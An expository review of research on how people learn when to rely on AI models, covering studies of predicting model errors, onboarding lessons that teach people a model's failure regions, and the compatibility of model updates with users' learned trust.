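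Using one answer to predict whether the next will be right works better for people than for language models. People who fail at easy things rarely succeed at hard ones, but language models follow this pattern less reliably. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, kept track of soccer players who swapped positions in one problem but failed on an almost identical one. It also solved a problem about income and saving but got a line of plain arithmetic wrong. In both cases, seeing the right answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

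Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people trust them with the wrong questions. They scored each model on how well people's beliefs matched its answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight given to misplaced trust. An α of 1 represents someone who uses the model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 represents someone who has to be 99% sure. After the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at an α of 1 (0.569) and the worst at an α of 99 (0.379).

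The second result is weak evidence for their conclusion. With α at 99, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 was hardly worse than much simpler models. The calculation also used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, not people's own answers.

### Teaching with well-chosen examples

If people generalize from cases they remember, a teacher can try to give them better cases. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) cite an earlier experiment in which seven hand-picked examples made people better at detecting a model's failures on questions about images. Mozannar and colleagues wanted software to pick the examples, so they needed a mathematical model of the learner.

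Their simulated learner compares each new case with the teaching examples. If one of them is similar enough, the learner does what that example taught, either relying on the AI or ignoring it. If several are similar enough, the learner follows the majority, giving closer examples more weight. If none is, the learner falls back on an old habit, such as asking the AI only when unsure.

Each example has a radius, which determines how far its lesson reaches. If the radius is too small, the lesson applies to hardly any new cases. If it is too large, it includes cases where the lesson is wrong. The software tries every available example with different radiuses and keeps the combination that most reduces the mistakes made by the learner and the AI together. It then looks for the next example in the same way. This may not find the best possible set, but if every lesson holds throughout its radius,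 the remaining mistakes number at most

0.63 × (mistakes with the best set) + 0.37 × (mistakes with no teaching)

For example, if there are 40 mistakes without teaching and 10 with the best set of examples, the software's set leaves at most about 21. This guarantee covers only learners who behave like the simulated one. The software works better with information about where the person tends to go wrong without the AI. In one simulation with 30 examples, leaving this information out removed about two-thirds of the benefit. The researchers ran the software without it when choosing examples for real people.

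Those people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let the AI answer instead. For each of nine teaching examples, they answered a question and then saw the right answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have relied on the AI. Next, they saw two examples that showed where the lesson stopped applying, and ten words typical of the region around the teaching example. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words.

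The researchers had examined a real model but found only a few small regions where it failed, so they simulated an AI for this experiment. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer, politics and music, and always wrong on the others. This let the researchers check whether a participant's rule was correct, but it also made the AI's failures much tidier than those of a real model.

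Even so, only 25 of the 50 people who received this training wrote the right rules. Another 14 wrote about the type of question or made their rules too narrow or too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a comparison group that studied examples chosen with the attribution method LIME, 14 of 50 people wrote the right rules.

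Everyone then answered 15 new questions without feedback. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. The trained group averaged 58.2, the LIME group 52.9 and an untrained group 57.6. But only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The training may have made up for not seeing it first, or it may have had little effect.

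Trained participants who had written the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those who hadn't. They may simply have been more careful, both in writing the rules and in answering the questions. They also made little use of their rules, even though the rules stayed on the screen during the test. When they let the AI answer, its answers scored 53.4 on average, not far above the 46.7 it scored over all questions. The AI was either always right or always wrong on a given topic, so someone who followed a complete set of correct rules would have scored close to 100 on the questions they left to it. Participants may have had trouble telling which topic a question belonged to, or they may have ignored their rules.

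### Teaching with written descriptions

Since half of the trained participants couldn't find the right rule, the next method provided written rules. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded how people decided with and without an AI's help. Software represented each case as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar cases. It then searched for regions of similar cases where people should change their behavior, for instance by ignoring an AI they usually followed. Each region had to be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases had to call for the same decision.

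A language model then described each region, based on 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The software looked for an outside example that seemed to fit the description and an inside example that didn't, and the language model revised the description with these added. In one case, the first description was about highways at night in various kinds of weather, and one of the outside examples was a busy city street at night. After two rounds, the description added that the highway had little traffic.

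The training started with a card of basic facts about the AI, including its inputs, training data and average accuracy. The card was partly inspired by *"Hello AI"* (2019), in which Cai and colleagues studied 21 pathologists to find out what clinicians want to know about an AI before they use it.

Facts like these may have limited value. In one task, the AI detected traffic lights in photographs, and its card listed an accuracy of 62% for photographs with one to four lights and 86% for those with none. Anyone who knew which figure applied to a photograph would already know whether it contained traffic lights. Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 paper also mentions an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019), in which an AI's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but less so after they had seen the AI at work.

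After the card, people took one lesson for each region. In each one, they made a decision about an example and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description of the region, the recommended decision, and how accurate people and the AI were there. They could also look through other examples from the region. At the end, they repeated the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on blurred photographs taken from cars and on exam questions that GPT-3.5 also answered. Some people also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI whenever a test case fell into one of the regions. These are the average shares of right answers:

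| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. People and the AI were about equally accurate on this task, so following the AI more often regardless of the picture would not have produced this gain.

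But people may have become better at the task itself, because they practiced on blurred photographs and learned the right answers. To check this, the researchers gave another group practice with feedback on examples found by an older method, without descriptions. This group scored 80.4%, not significantly better than people who had no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as evidence that the lessons provided more than familiarity with the task. However, the gap between this group and the one that got descriptions was only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the descriptions may have added nothing.

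On exam questions, the lessons had no measurable effect. The researchers note that GPT-3.5 had far more knowledge than the participants, and that its explanations often included signs of uncertainty, so people could already see when to be careful. The potential gain was also small. GPT-3.5 got about 27 of every 100 questions wrong. Someone who learned to spot nine of those errors and answered half of the nine correctly would gain only 4.5 points, even if they never rejected a right answer. The margins of error were wide enough that the experiment could have missed a gain of four points.

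### Which failures are worth teaching?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why the lessons on exam questions had failed. One possibility was that the model had no failure patterns worth learning. They used two measures to decide whether a group of questions deserved a lesson:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all of the model's errors

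error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and 30 of them are in a group of questions where it also gets 20 right. The group's coverage is 0.30 (30 of 100 errors) and its error ratio is 1.5 (30 wrong to 20 right), so the model is wrong on 60% of the group. A vague group such as "complex problems" might have a coverage of 0.90, but a warning about it is not much use if the model usually gets such problems right.

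They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least one time in three. They note that a lower threshold might be appropriate in medicine, where errors are more serious. On the health questions in the same exam collection, GPT-3.5's error ratio reached the threshold in two subjects, which together accounted for 36.7% of its errors. In mathematics, it reached the threshold in every subject. A lack of error patterns therefore doesn't explain why the lessons failed.

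Better models may have fewer failure patterns to teach. On 4,900 school math problems, GPT-3.5 passed the threshold for five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o passed it for only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a person who had learned that pattern would have no warning of nearly nine in ten of its errors. (These figures exclude a skill with 0% accuracy, which would make the error ratio infinite.) However, the researchers grouped the problems only by the skills listed in school standards, and other groupings might reveal more patterns.

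Software also has to find these patterns without knowing the labels. Stringham and colleagues compared several methods by having a language model rate how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). The 2023 method scored between 2.4 and 3.3, depending on the model and the questions. Giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common scored between 2.2 and 4.5, and did better in 10 of 14 comparisons.

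By their account, a description rated 3 often leaves out something important. A lower score can mean the description points to the wrong thing. One description of a weakness in multiplying and dividing fractions, which scored 2, stressed addition and subtraction, so someone who relied on it would double-check the wrong problems. The ratings also measure only whether a method found the known patterns, so a method could score well and still produce false warnings.

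### Predicting when the model will be wrong

Stringham and colleagues also question whether the accuracy of people's final answers is the right measure. A person may know that GPT-3.5 is likely to be wrong about a question and still have no better answer. They therefore repeated the experiment with exam questions but asked people only whether they would use the model for each one.

The researchers first tried the task with six online workers but trusted only two to have understood it, so they recruited 20 people they could reach personally, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 questions, participants chose to use the AI, not to use it, or to say they were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and considered the same questions again in a different order.

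Eighteen of the 20 people improved, and the effect size was 0.88 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. But there was no control group that answered the questions twice without the lessons, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about the same questions a second time.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Some questions matched none of the descriptions, and the correct response was to recognize this. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0% to 63%, but nobody could have known the descriptions before the lessons. If these were five of the 20 questions, as the paper's account suggests, they raised the average by about 16 percentage points. The average gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for the rest, so these five questions may explain most of the improvement.

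The results for individual subjects are better evidence that people learned something about the model. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, both subjects that the descriptions mentioned.

On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. People expected the model to fail in 16 cases before the lessons and in only three afterwards. No description mentioned moral scenarios, but one said that the model did well on sociology questions, and Stringham and colleagues think people applied this to moral scenarios too. If so, a true statement about one subject led people to trust the model on another where they had been right to doubt it. The percentages are based on only about 25 answers, but the change is too large to dismiss.

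People made the opposite mistake on machine learning questions, where accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, probably because they applied a warning about mathematics and quantitative calculations. In both cases, they seem to have remembered the lesson but misjudged where it applied, like the participants in the 2021 experiment whose rules were too broad. A better description might have named the related subjects it did not cover.

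### When the model changes

In these onboarding experiments, people took the test in the same session as the lessons, with the AI they had just learned about. Developers replace language models often, and much of a lesson can then go out of date. In Stringham and colleagues' data, five math skills deserved a warning with GPT-3.5, and at most one of them still did with GPT-4o. People who kept following the old warnings would waste time on problems the new model usually gets right.

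New errors are more dangerous when they occur where people have learned to trust the model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will have to return to the hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version with 98% accuracy that makes its errors on elderly patients. If she checks the AI's advice only for younger patients, and all of the old version's 50 errors per 1,000 patients concerned that group, she had a chance to catch every one. She would accept all 20 of the new version's errors because they concern patients for whom she doesn't check the advice.

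To measure this risk, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85. If the new version gets the same 80 right and five more, its compatibility is 1. If all 15 of its errors are on cases the old version got right, it gets only 65 of those 80 right, and its compatibility is 0.81. Its accuracy is 85% either way, so a developer who looks only at accuracy can't tell the two updates apart.

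The researchers used an online game to study the effect on people. Workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They gained 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the computer work out the right answer, which earned them nothing. The game assigned defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them, but people could learn when Marvin failed. For one worker, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square.

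Marvin was right about 80 of every 100 objects at first, so people who always accepted its advice would break even. Its 20 errors were all on blue squares, and people who knew this could earn $3.20 by accepting its advice on everything else. If an update raises its accuracy to 85% but the 15 remaining errors are all on other objects, people who keep their old habit will gain $2.60 and lose $2.40, leaving them with 20 cents. If Marvin instead fails only on small blue squares after the update, the old habit still earns $3.20, and people can earn $3.40 once they notice that it is now right about the larger ones. With these payments, people have much more to lose from an incompatible update than to gain from a compatible one.

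Halfway through the real game, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Teams did better after a compatible update, but after an incompatible one they did worse than teams that had kept the less accurate version, because workers had to relearn when to expect Marvin to fail. Their performance eventually stabilized. They saw the result of every decision, which made relearning easier than it would be for people who rarely find out whether a model was right.

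Successive versions of a real prediction model can be far from compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict repeat offending, unpaid loans and deaths in the hospital, first on 200 records and then on 5,000. The second version was always better, but its compatibility with the first was between 0.40 and 0.76. At 0.40, the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Going from 200 records to 5,000 is a drastic update, however, and smaller ones may cause fewer new errors.

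Developers can reduce the problem by adding an extra penalty in training for errors on cases that the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for new errors

A larger λ makes the update more compatible. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, some gain in compatibility was possible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The harm from a new error also depends on the user, since new errors matter less in cases the user always checks. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adapted the penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users.

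Another option is to retrain people after each update. Bansal and colleagues doubt this is always practical, because updates can be frequent, training takes experts' time, and a change in a model's errors often can't be summarized in a way people understand. The methods Stringham and colleagues tested might eventually produce such summaries automatically, but the descriptions these methods produce are not yet reliable enough.

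People who have learned more cues may also lose less accuracy when a model is updated. When Russell and colleagues switched to a new model, one of their five expert judges missed most of the AI articles because the cues that expert relied on no longer worked, while the other four mostly stayed accurate. People who have learned only one cue that a model is wrong could lose their skill just as suddenly.
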